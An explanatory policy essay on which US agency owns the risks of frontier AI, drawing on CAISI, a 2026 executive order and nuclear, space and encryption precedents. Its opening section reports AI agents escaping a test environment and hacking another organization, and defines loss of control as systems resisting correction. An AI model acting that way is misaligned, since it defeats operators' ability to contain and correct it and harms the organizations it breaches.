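# Which part of government is responsible for the risks of advanced AI?

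## What would it mean for a government to own the risks of advanced AI?

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and carry out a long computer task by itself, so its dangers are rarely confined to one industry. Private companies build nearly all of these models. The leading developers in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and none of them needs a federal license to release a new model.

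Three risks dominate the discussion. The most immediate is cyberattack. A model that finds and exploits software flaws faster than people can repair them could help criminals or foreign states break into banks, hospitals and power networks. The second risk is that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological or nuclear weapon. *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Jim Mitre, 2025) calls such a model a "malicious mentor". The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Small versions of this have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organization's computers, according to the CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’* (Gold). Anthropic and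 Meta soon reported similar incidents.

Which part of the government is supposed to deal with all this? People in Washington have wondered for years. In June 2023 an industry source told Axios that there was a lack of cohesion and a fear that it would get worse. Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, compared the situation to the early internet, over which more than 18 agencies ended up with some authority. Three years later Gold found little consensus in the White House on who was ultimately responsible for overseeing AI. (Administration officials defended the spread of roles as the right approach to a technology that touches so many industries.)

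### Four tests of an owner

"Responsible" is a slippery word here, because an agency can have a task without having any means of carrying it out. "Owner" is more useful if it has a strict meaning. A body owns a risk when it passes four tests:

1. It has the duty to manage the risk, so that doing nothing counts as a failure.
2. It has the legal power to find out what it needs to know and to make others act, whether or not they agree.
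3. It has the expertise to judge the danger with its own staff, without taking a company's word for it.
4. It answers for failure. When something goes wrong, Congress and the public know which official to call, and that official cannot point to someone else.

An agency can own a risk without owning the technology or managing the risk alone, as car safety shows. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars carrying crash-test dummies into walls, publishes its findings and sets national standards. If a common defect starts killing drivers, Congress can summon one administrator to explain. Carmakers still design the cars, and states still license the drivers.

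An agency can easily meet some of the four tests and fail others. One with experts but no power can only write warnings, while one with power but no experts has to guess, and will tend either to hold back or to use blunt measures.

### Five functions and the expertise-authority gap

The work also needs to be divided. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a June briefing on planned AI talks between the US and China, separates five functions. Technical evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do. National-security review means judging how much the results matter, given what foreign states and criminals are trying to do. Industrial policy means weighing what a delay or restriction would cost American companies and whether Chinese rivals would gain. Diplomacy covers dealings with other governments. Political authorization is the decision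 itself, made by someone with enough authority for it to hold. These functions are spread across Washington, and according to the briefing, no agency combines all five.

An owner probably doesn't need to combine all five. The highway safety agency, for example, doesn't negotiate treaties. An owner of frontier AI risk could leave talks with Beijing to diplomats and still pass the four tests if it could evaluate models, judge what the results meant for security, and either make the decision or bring it quickly to someone who could.

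The more important idea in the Asia Society briefing is the *expertise-authority gap*. The officials who know how to test a frontier model lack power over it, and the agencies with the strongest national-security powers are not built to test one. Testing requires interpreting benchmark scores, noticing unexpected abilities, and working out how the conditions of a release change the danger. Evaluators keep these skills fresh through regular contact with the companies, which, according to the briefing, only one small unit in the Commerce Department really has.

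The phrase slightly overstates the security agencies' authority, though. The same briefing describes powers specific to frontier models, including monitoring them and controlling their release, as "basically non-existent". The security agencies do have strong authority over related matters (government networks, classified information, foreign threats) and a lot of influence in any argument. They also have some expertise, and the briefing credits the National Security Agency with a good deal of it. Moving the testers into a security agency would not by itself close the gap, because someone would still have to create the powers to monitor frontier models and control their release.

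### The bodies involved

The small unit in Commerce is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed a September order that requires federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

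According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's role is to be the AI industry's main point of contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release model evaluations by May 2026. CAISI can make recommendations, but it cannot require developers to submit a model or block a model's release.

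CAISI is also small. Gold put it at roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, compared with three times the staff at its British counterpart. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News gives its budget as $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. The two figures are compatible because, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a separate $10 million loan spread over two years brings the working total to about $15 million. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a bare minimum. The higher figure is an advocate's estimate, since IFP wants CAISI to grow, but it is based on interviews with evaluation organizations and a comparison with staffing at the British institute.

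Congress has not settled CAISI's funding either. A House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient", proposed $100 million and then withdrew the proposal. A contest within the administration over who directs CAISI is part of the reason it has no permanent head.

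The other main document is President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to jointly build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model that exceeds a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access before sharing the model with other trusted partners. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, appears in this section only as one of those the three agencies must consult.

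| Body | What it can do | What it lacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department and CAISI | Test models by agreement with developers; Commerce also controls exports | CAISI has no power to require a test or block a release, and little money | Asia Society, IFP |
| National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency | Decide which models count as covered | Power to demand access; a role under the order beyond cyber | Federal Register |
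| CISA, in the Homeland Security Department | Issue binding directives on civilian federal networks; help infrastructure operators | Power over AI developers; early access to models | Federal Register, IFP |
| Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration | Test models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret setting, as they have done since April 2024 | Any say over release; the known tests cover one developer, Anthropic | Asia Society |
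| Treasury | Co-lead the June framework; set up a clearinghouse for software flaws; lead on talks with China | A background in AI; enough staff | Federal Register, Asia Society |
| National Cyber Director (White House) | Coordinate cyber policy; advise the NSA on covered models | Model testers; a mandate beyond cyber | Asia Society |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (White House) | Shape national AI strategy; advise the NSA on covered models | Much record of work on governing frontier models | Asia Society |
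| State Department | Negotiate on arms control and strategic stability | Technical capacity to judge models | Asia Society |
| Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office | Run the military's own AI programs | A remit outside the military; a public list of who runs what | Vincent |

Commerce is unusual because it has both the best testers, at CAISI, and real legal power through export controls, which it used in 2026 to restrict models from Anthropic. But those controls are meant to govern what foreigners may obtain, and CAISI doesn't administer them.

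Loss of control has no clear place in any of these rows. The June order's benchmark concerns cyber capabilities. CAISI's published list of priorities names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list is open-ended ("such as"), but it doesn't mention AI systems that resist correction. An official at CAISI could reasonably decide to test for that anyway, but no one would be failing in a stated duty if CAISI didn't.

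### A million programmers

In March 2025, Mitre asked a Senate subcommittee what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Mitre, who heads research on global and emerging risks at the research organization RAND, chose the example because so much skilled labor could upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cyberspace. In a recorded version of the testimony, Mitre urged officials to plan for such contingencies in advance. The arrangements of late 2026 provide at least a partial answer to Mitre's question.

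Most officials would learn of the model from the public announcement. A few might know earlier if the company had chosen to tell them through its agreement with CAISI or the June framework. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to all the models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework has gaps even for willing companies. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the White House told developers that the framework would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 30 days of access also count back from a planned release to partners. A company that kept its million programmers in-house, to write its own software and design its next model, might never plan such a release.

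The government had something like a rehearsal in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. According to IFP, the White House hastily assembled a task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting, and CISA, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later.

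The NSA would test cyber capabilities, and CAISI would test much of the rest. Testing is slow. A model's score depends heavily on the software tools around it, so evaluators have to try many setups to find out what it can do at its best. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or the question was faulty. CAISI's staff of about thirty would do this for a product meant to outwork a million experts. The order would also give evaluators no threshold for testing whether the company could still control the model.

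If the tests came back alarming, the NSA could designate the model as covered, and the company could not refuse the label. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the agency decides by a secret benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest. But the label doesn't block the model's release. The company may still decline to hand over the model, and the order expressly bars using its testing provisions as authority for a mandatory license or permit. Commerce could try export controls again, and the president could call the chief executive. Beyond that, a delay would depend mostly on the company's consent.

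Now suppose the company goes ahead, and six months later somebody uses the model to shut down a chain of hospitals. The Treasury secretary helped lead the framework. The NSA's director decided whether the model met the threshold, on advice from the National Cyber Director and others. CISA was supposed to help the hospitals, and Commerce employs the testers. There is also now a coordinator, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump put in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026 (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Each of these officials could truthfully say that they had done their part and that the decision to release the model was never theirs.

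Members of Congress have already run into a mild form of this problem. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd asked about reports that CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had orders to stop publishing its findings. He sent his letter, *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), to the National Cyber Director and the White House science director, neither of whom works at Commerce. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why CAISI had no permanent director.

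## Why did earlier strategic technologies have a government owner?

One popular explanation for the confusion over which part of government is responsible for AI is that private companies built it. Asia Society describes AI as the first technology of such importance that government neither developed nor incubated. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, contrasts it with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, in which the state was heavily involved. Telecommunications fits this contrast poorly, since a private company, AT&T, built most of the American telephone network. If the explanation is right, technologies come with a government owner only when the government builds them.

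Ownership of nuclear technology changed over time. The Army built the atomic bomb but had to give up control of it within a year and a half of Hiroshima. Private companies later built nuclear power plants, but each plant still needed a federal agency's permission.

### The Army builds the bomb and loses it

The atomic bomb project began under civilian scientists. In 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over most of it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the need for security favored putting one of the armed services in charge, and the Corps was the logical choice because it knew how to build large plants. The Corps got $54 million, about 60 percent of the proposed 1943 budget, and the scientists kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants.

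General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project and had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. According to Atomic Archive, secrecy let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, as long as the White House supported the project.

The Army still had no lasting right to the bomb, and the fight over who would inherit it took most of a year, according to the Department of Energy's history of the project (2010). In October 1945 President Truman backed a bill that kept a strong role for the military. Many of the project's own scientists objected to military control of peacetime research and to penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking security rules, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon then proposed a commission of five full-time civilians. Groves opposed McMahon's bill, partly because civilians would hold the weapons, but Congress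 passed it. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over on January 1, 1947.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the AEC the exclusive owner of the plants that made fissionable material, meaning the enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission also owned the material. If a private laboratory lawfully made some with its own money, the AEC took title to it and paid compensation. The act also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons.

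Congress controlled information in a similar way. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The definition didn't depend on who had discovered the data or paid for the work. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

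The Atomic Energy Commission easily met the four tests of an owner: it had a duty, sweeping powers, its own laboratories, and five commissioners who were clearly responsible for any failures. Its legal powers came from the statute and would have applied equally to a company that had built a uranium plant on its own.

### The commission's conflict of interest

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on technical data and allowed private reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the change mostly to fear of losing prestige and influence to the Soviet Union, in what one Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) commissioner called a "nuclear power race". The government still owned the fuel, which it lent to power companies. A company needed a permit from the AEC to build a reactor and then a license to run it. By 1962 six sizable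 power reactors were operating, two of them without a government subsidy.

So the technology kept its government owner even though it was in private hands. This was a problem because the owner now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power, and protect the public from it. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

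The conflict soon became public. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. Michigan's governor asked for the experts' report, and the AEC refused to hand it over.

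The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on the condition that the company settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily do this, but argued that waiting might delay "a very important program". The four tests don't detect this problem, because a body can pass all of them and still badly want to approve a project.

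Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked its staff whether to split the AEC. The staff advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for an agency that only regulated. Congress settled for smaller reforms in 1957. It gave the safety panel a legal basis, made the panel's reports on license applications public, and required public hearings. It attached these reforms to a bill the AEC badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government insurance for each reactor accident on top of the $60 million available from private insurers.

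A worse episode came in 1970 and 1971, when researchers in Idaho tested the emergency cooling meant to keep a reactor's core from melting if a pipe broke. They heated a simulated core electrically, let its cooling water escape, and injected emergency water. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, and differed from a real reactor in other ways, so the result proved little about working plants. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld information from the Joint Committee. It had been moving money out of this kind of research to pay for breeder reactors, and its chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder while utilities pressed for faster licensing.

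Walker and Wellock credit the AEC with some concern for safety. Its staff quickly wrote interim rules that would force some plants to run at lower power, and they often imposed requirements that the industry disliked. In this account, the conflict of interest most clearly damaged trust in the AEC, because people stopped believing it even when it was right. Walker and Wellock may favor this version of events because they were historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work. But complaints about the conflict were common at the time. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill to break up the AEC, cited growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the industry and promoting its technology.

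The AEC's ownership also did not cover every risk from nuclear power. Nuclear plants discharged warm water into rivers and lakes, which could harm fish. When critics asked the AEC to regulate this in the 1960s, it replied that Congress had given it authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. The AEC then opposed bills to widen its authority unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared putting nuclear power at a disadvantage. Congress eventually extended the rules to most coal and oil plants.

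By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to split the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics wanted a regulator that didn't also promote nuclear power. Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and two successor agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over development and became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

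Splitting the AEC had a drawback that matters for AI. Under the Senate committee's plan, the development agency received the AEC's extensive technical staff and national laboratories, while the regulator grew out of the AEC's Regulatory Division. The regulator could refuse approval, but it did not directly control the best laboratories, which remain in the Energy Department today.

### Space has two owners

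The government built space technology itself and still had to decide who was in charge of it. The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* gave a new civilian agency, NASA, responsibility for the government's space activities. The Defense Department kept those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or national defense.

Congress expected NASA and the military to disagree, so it set up a liaison committee with equal numbers of members from each. If the defense secretary and NASA's administrator couldn't agree, either could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final. The basic division between NASA and the military outlasted the committee, whose functions passed to the president, according to the notes in Congress's *Coordination of Aeronautical and Space Activities* (2010).

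Frontier AI would be harder to divide this way. A spy satellite and a moon rocket are different objects with different budgets, but a single AI model can both repair a bank's software and find a way to break into it.

### Gene splicing and encryption

Universities, not government laboratories, led the development of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Worried scientists agreed to suspend some experiments. In February 1975 more than 140 molecular biologists endorsed the pause at a conference at Asilomar in California, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, got the job of turning the scientists' principles into detailed rules.

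The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research on June 23, 1976. They applied to its own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors, and NIH expected other laboratories to adopt them (National Institutes of Health, 1976). Other federal agencies later agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). A company that spent its own money did not have to follow the guidelines. Genentech, one of the first companies founded to sell products made with recombinant DNA, had opened that April.

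Officials saw immediately that the guidelines didn't bind privately funded laboratories. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to explore every way of getting all sectors to follow the guidelines. But government lawyers agreed that if no statute allowed regulation of private laboratories, the president couldn't create that power by executive order. A federal committee recommended new legislation in 1977. Congress never passed it, and companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

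This is the closest precedent for CAISI, which also depends on companies' cooperation. It is fairly encouraging, because no disaster followed. But biologists learned within a few years that most of the experiments were less dangerous than they had feared, and NIH relaxed its rules. The arrangement never had to restrain a company that wanted to do something truly dangerous. NIH also had leverage that CAISI lacks, since most of the leading researchers in the 1970s needed its grants.

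Civilian encryption had the opposite problem, because two agencies wanted the lead. The NSA had most of the government's expertise in codes, while the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) was responsible for setting civilian agencies' technical standards. In 1977 the Bureau adopted an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard. The NSA had helped evaluate the design and had persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough, so critics suspected that the agency wanted a code it could break.

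In 1984 President Reagan put the NSA's director in charge of protecting government computer systems, including some that held sensitive but unclassified information. Many in Congress disliked the idea of a spy agency supervising civilian data. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave responsibility for civilian federal systems back to the National Bureau of Standards, which was to use the NSA's technical advice. In 1989 the two agencies set up a joint working group with three members from each. But the NSA had far more money and cryptographers, and in practice it kept much of its influence.

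The 1987 law covered only the government's own systems, not those of companies. Federal officials could restrict exports of encryption products but had no general power over what Americans used within the country. In 1993, the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys the government could obtain with legal authorization. Private companies did not have to adopt it, few wanted it, and the plan failed.

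### What made an owner

Funding gave the government a limited kind of ownership. NIH could set conditions for people who took its grants, and the Army could command a project it paid for, but neither could use its budget to control someone who didn't need the money. Funding gives the government little control over AI, because private investors and the companies' own revenues pay for the leading models. Government contracts give officials some influence, but a company can survive without them.

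Secrecy influenced which agency took charge of the bomb and protected that agency from interference. It also helped the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hide its experts' doubts about the reactor near Detroit. Frontier AI also involves many secrets, but most of them belong to companies. A developer's training methods, for example, are trade secrets. No law restricts knowledge of how to build a dangerous model as soon as someone discovers it.

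A government monopoly on atomic technology was practical because the technology depended on uranium, a physical substance, and on enormous plants to enrich it. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced computer chip, since training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips in buildings that are difficult to hide. But chips have many ordinary uses, private companies already own most of them, and a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Controlling chips might slow the development of new models but would do little about a model that had already leaked.

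The statute mattered most because only a statute gave the AEC power over companies that used their own money. Congress could extend that power to private reactors without the government having to build them. NIH had no such statute, so it depended on companies' goodwill. Frontier AI has no comparable statute either, only the voluntary arrangements in the June order.

A stronger version of the popular explanation is that such a statute is easier to pass when the government built the technology, which is probably true. In 1946 the government already owned nearly everything that Congress transferred to the AEC, and the Army was the main loser. A similar law for AI would take power, and perhaps property, from some of the richest companies in the world. But that obstacle is political, and Congress can create an owner for a product's risks long after private companies have started selling it, as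 it did with the highway safety agency.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

If the problem is that private companies are building advanced AI, the government could build it instead. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made this the first of its 32 recommendations. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain. It also wanted the government to offer long contracts to leading AI, cloud and data center companies, so private firms would still have done much of the work. A journalist's critique, *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race to build superintelligent AI*, described the evidence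 for the proposal as "threadbare".

A government project would have a director, a budget and its own researchers, so it could close the expertise-authority gap for the models it built. It wouldn't cover the models that companies already sell or the open-weight models people have downloaded. To cover those, officials would also need power over private developers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct parts of industry for national defense. The government might in effect ban private training of frontier models by taking most of the necessary computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that this use of the law is open to dispute, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

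The project would also revive the AEC's conflict of interest in a more severe form. The AEC judged civilian reactors that other people had designed and paid for, whereas the head of an AGI project would be judging the project's own model, probably while officials warned that China was about to finish first. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start such a project, but warns that a careless one could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

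The paper proposes that the team estimating the risk of catastrophe be separate from the people managing it. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue the case anonymously. Most importantly, Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of a new model. The AEC's safety panel had no such power in 1956, when the commissioners went ahead despite its doubts.

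Hastings-Woodhouse also counts the board as part of the project's leadership. This is a weakness because board members might start to see a delay as their own failure, as Strauss did when Congress complained that industry was moving too slowly. Congress could instead give the veto to a separate agency, as it did with reactors in 1974. That agency would need its own people who could test a frontier model, and would compete for them with both the companies and the government's project. The Joint Committee's staff had the same worry about nuclear engineers in 1956.

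## Why do agencies claim some new risks and avoid others?

Congress has not given the risks of frontier AI to any one agency, so agencies have some freedom to choose which parts of the problem to claim. Political scientists have studied this kind of choice since the 1960s. Much of their evidence comes from the armed services and the intelligence agencies, some of which now want a role in AI.

### Fighting over a spy plane

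In early October 1962, American analysts suspected that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in western Cuba. On October 4 the committee that approved spy flights decided to send a U-2 to look, but the successful flight didn't take place until ten days later. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, blamed much of the delay on an argument over who would fly. Because Cuban defenses might shoot the plane down, the Defense Department wanted a uniformed Air Force officer to fly it instead of a CIA pilot. The CIA replied that this was an intelligence operation and that its U-2s were better at avoiding missiles. The State Department pressed for something less risky, such as a drone. Air Force pilots eventually learned to fly the CIA's U-2s.

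Allison considered the delay a failure, but a nearly inevitable one. Many jobs don't fit neatly into one organization's jurisdiction, and "vigorous organizations are imperialistic".

Allison complained that most writers on foreign policy treat a country as one person choosing moves in a chess game, and proposed two alternatives. In one, a government's actions are the output of large organizations following their usual routines. In the other, they result from bargaining among officials who share power and disagree about what to do. Each official may get part of what they want, and the combined outcome may be one that none of them intended. So the US government may never have decided to leave the risk of losing control of AI unassigned.

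Allison's best-known rule is "where you stand depends on where you sit," meaning that an official's job is a good guide to the official's opinions. During a dispute over the B-36 bomber, an admiral predictably called the plane a bad gamble, while the Air Force secretary praised its ability to destroy distant targets. Allison thought the rule was reliable for budgets and weapons purchases, but allowed that personality and old commitments also matter. The rule needs some caution because Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of all three of his models and concluded that the models needed substantial reformulation.

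In *Inside Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1967) described each agency as having a territory of policy. An agency decides alone in its heartland. The territory also includes a no-man's-land further out, where several agencies have influence but none dominates. Frontier AI is mostly no-man's-land at present, so an agency that expands into it can expect to compete with others doing the same.

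### Autonomy, mission and blame

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) argues that agencies often prefer autonomy to growth, which may help explain why none has fought to take on the risk of losing control of AI. Agency heads want a clear set of tasks, few rivals and little interference, and may turn down a bigger budget that threatens those things. Agencies therefore look for work that nobody else is doing and defend the work they have. They are wary of joint projects, and they avoid tasks that don't suit their mission or would anger their supporters. Under J. Edgar Hoover, for example, the FBI resisted taking on drug enforcement.

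An agency's staff also influence its priorities. *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) explains Wilson's argument that frontline workers create an agency's culture through their daily work, while its executives guard its turf and secure its funding. Official goals are often too vague to guide staff. A review of Wilson's book by the blogger davekasten gives the example of promoting the country's "long-range security and well-being", which could justify almost anything. Staff therefore fall back on what they know how to do. An expert in computer intrusion who sees a powerful AI model will naturally ask whether it can break into networks, but may never ask whether its developer can still switch it off.

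Fear of blame is another reason to refuse a task. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward issues off the agenda, finding scapegoats or passing responsibility to others. The argument probably extends to the political appointees who run agencies. It applies especially well to preventing rare disasters, because few people notice when the official in charge succeeds, but everyone knows whom to blame if a disaster happens.

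Some evidence points the other way. Experiments by David Miller and Andrew Reeves, which PoliSciData summarizes, found that the public thinks better of leaders who accept responsibility for a crisis than of those who deflect it. But this finding applies to leaders who already face a crisis. The same research suggests that leaders are better off avoiding crises altogether, so it gives an agency little reason to volunteer for a dangerous job.

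### Why authority ends up in pieces

Agencies also influence the powers Congress gives to other agencies. In *Flawed by Design*, Zegart studied three bodies from the start of the Cold War: the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA. Existing departments fought to protect their own intelligence services, so the CIA began without the legal authority to do its assigned job. The Navy similarly weakened the Joint Chiefs, whose poor design lasted for nearly forty years. Only the National Security Council overcame its early handicaps, because presidents found loopholes that let them rebuild its staff. Three cases are not many, but anyone who designs a new AI agency will have to bargain with departments that would lose power to it, and may have to accept a weak agency to get one at all.

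Even without sabotage, Congress often divides authority. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, distinguish several ways of doing this:

- Agencies can have nearly the same job. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law.
- Congress can split a job by subject. The Food and Drug Administration covers most food, while the Agriculture Department covers meat and poultry.
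- Agencies with different missions may have to cooperate on one task, as park managers and border police do along the Mexican border.
- A project may need several agencies' approval, so that any of them can block it.

Frontier AI testing is most like the food example, because nuclear risk goes to the Energy Department and cyber risk goes largely to the NSA. Dividing responsibility by subject works only if someone thinks of every subject. Freeman and Rossi warn that such division can worsen risks to the entire system when no agency is responsible for the whole. They were referring to financial regulation, where several federal regulators watched their own sectors while some institutions escaped supervision.

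Congress creates overlapping authority partly because its committees like new powers to go to the agencies they oversee. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* traces duplicate programs to this committee system. Shared authority also lets members take credit when things go well and blame someone else's agency when they don't. Freeman and Rossi also offer explanations more favorable to Congress. Lawmakers may want several kinds of expertise, or may want to make it harder for an industry to capture its regulator. Two sides in Congress may each distrust the other's favorite agency and compromise by using both. The overlap may also have built up unplanned over decades from separate laws.

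The chances of reform depend partly on why responsibilities are muddled. Members of Congress might welcome help with an accidental muddle, but they will defend one that protects them from blame. Merging agencies doesn't necessarily help. After the September 11 attacks, Congress combined parts of the work of more than forty agencies in the Department of Homeland Security, and Freeman and Rossi found that disputes over jurisdiction persisted.

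Agencies do still work together. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* reports that most joint policymaking between agencies is voluntary rather than ordered by Congress or the president. This is a serious problem for any theory in which officials care only about turf, but a smaller one for Wilson, since agencies can gain from cooperating on work they already do. The harder test is whether any agency will take on work that no agency has yet.

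### The arithmetic of shared blame

Suppose a disaster that would cost 100 has a 10 percent chance of happening, and an agency could cut that chance to 5 percent by spending 4 on monitoring. The expected loss would fall from 10 to 5, so monitoring would bring a net gain of 1. An agency that is solely responsible for the risk and expects to be held accountable for the whole loss will pay for the monitoring.

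Now suppose that five agencies share responsibility and each expects a fifth of the blame. An agency that pays for the monitoring still spends 4, but its own expected blame falls only from 2 to 1, so it ends up 3 worse off. The same is true for every agency, so none pays, even though monitoring would be worthwhile for the five together. With these numbers, an agency must expect at least 80 percent of the blame before it will pay for the monitoring on its own.

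The agencies could agree to split the cost equally, so that each pays 0.8 and gains 1. But an agency would do better still if it could get the other four to cover the full cost, because it would gain 1 and pay nothing. The agreement could therefore easily break down unless someone can enforce it.

Volunteering looks even worse if it changes who gets the blame. Suppose the agency that starts monitoring becomes known as the one in charge and will take all the blame if the disaster happens anyway. Before volunteering, it expected blame of 2. Now it spends 4 on monitoring and expects blame of 5, for a total of 9. Volunteering has left the agency 7 worse off, even though it made the country safer.

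Many real officials care about preventing a disaster whether or not they would be blamed for it, and that could easily lead them to take on a risk that the example predicts they would neglect. An agency may also want the job, even with the extra blame, if Congress pays for the monitoring and adds funds the agency can use elsewhere. The example therefore predicts neglect mainly for risks that come with no budget.

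### The case for a second watcher

The political scientist Martin Landau gave the classic argument against relying on a single organization in a 1969 article, and it may also apply to giving one agency all the blame for a risk. Landau had been on an airliner with a damaged rudder, and the pilot explained afterward that other features of the aircraft had compensated for it. Airliners are reliable because they contain many backups, but administrators often treat overlap between agencies as waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) gives the example of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who used his budgeting system to look for duplicates, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighter planes, and tried to replace them with one best design.

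Backups can greatly reduce the chance that a system fails. Farnam Street quotes an example from Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* about a car with independent brake circuits, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The chance that all of them fail is 1 in 100 with two circuits and 1 in 1,000 with three.

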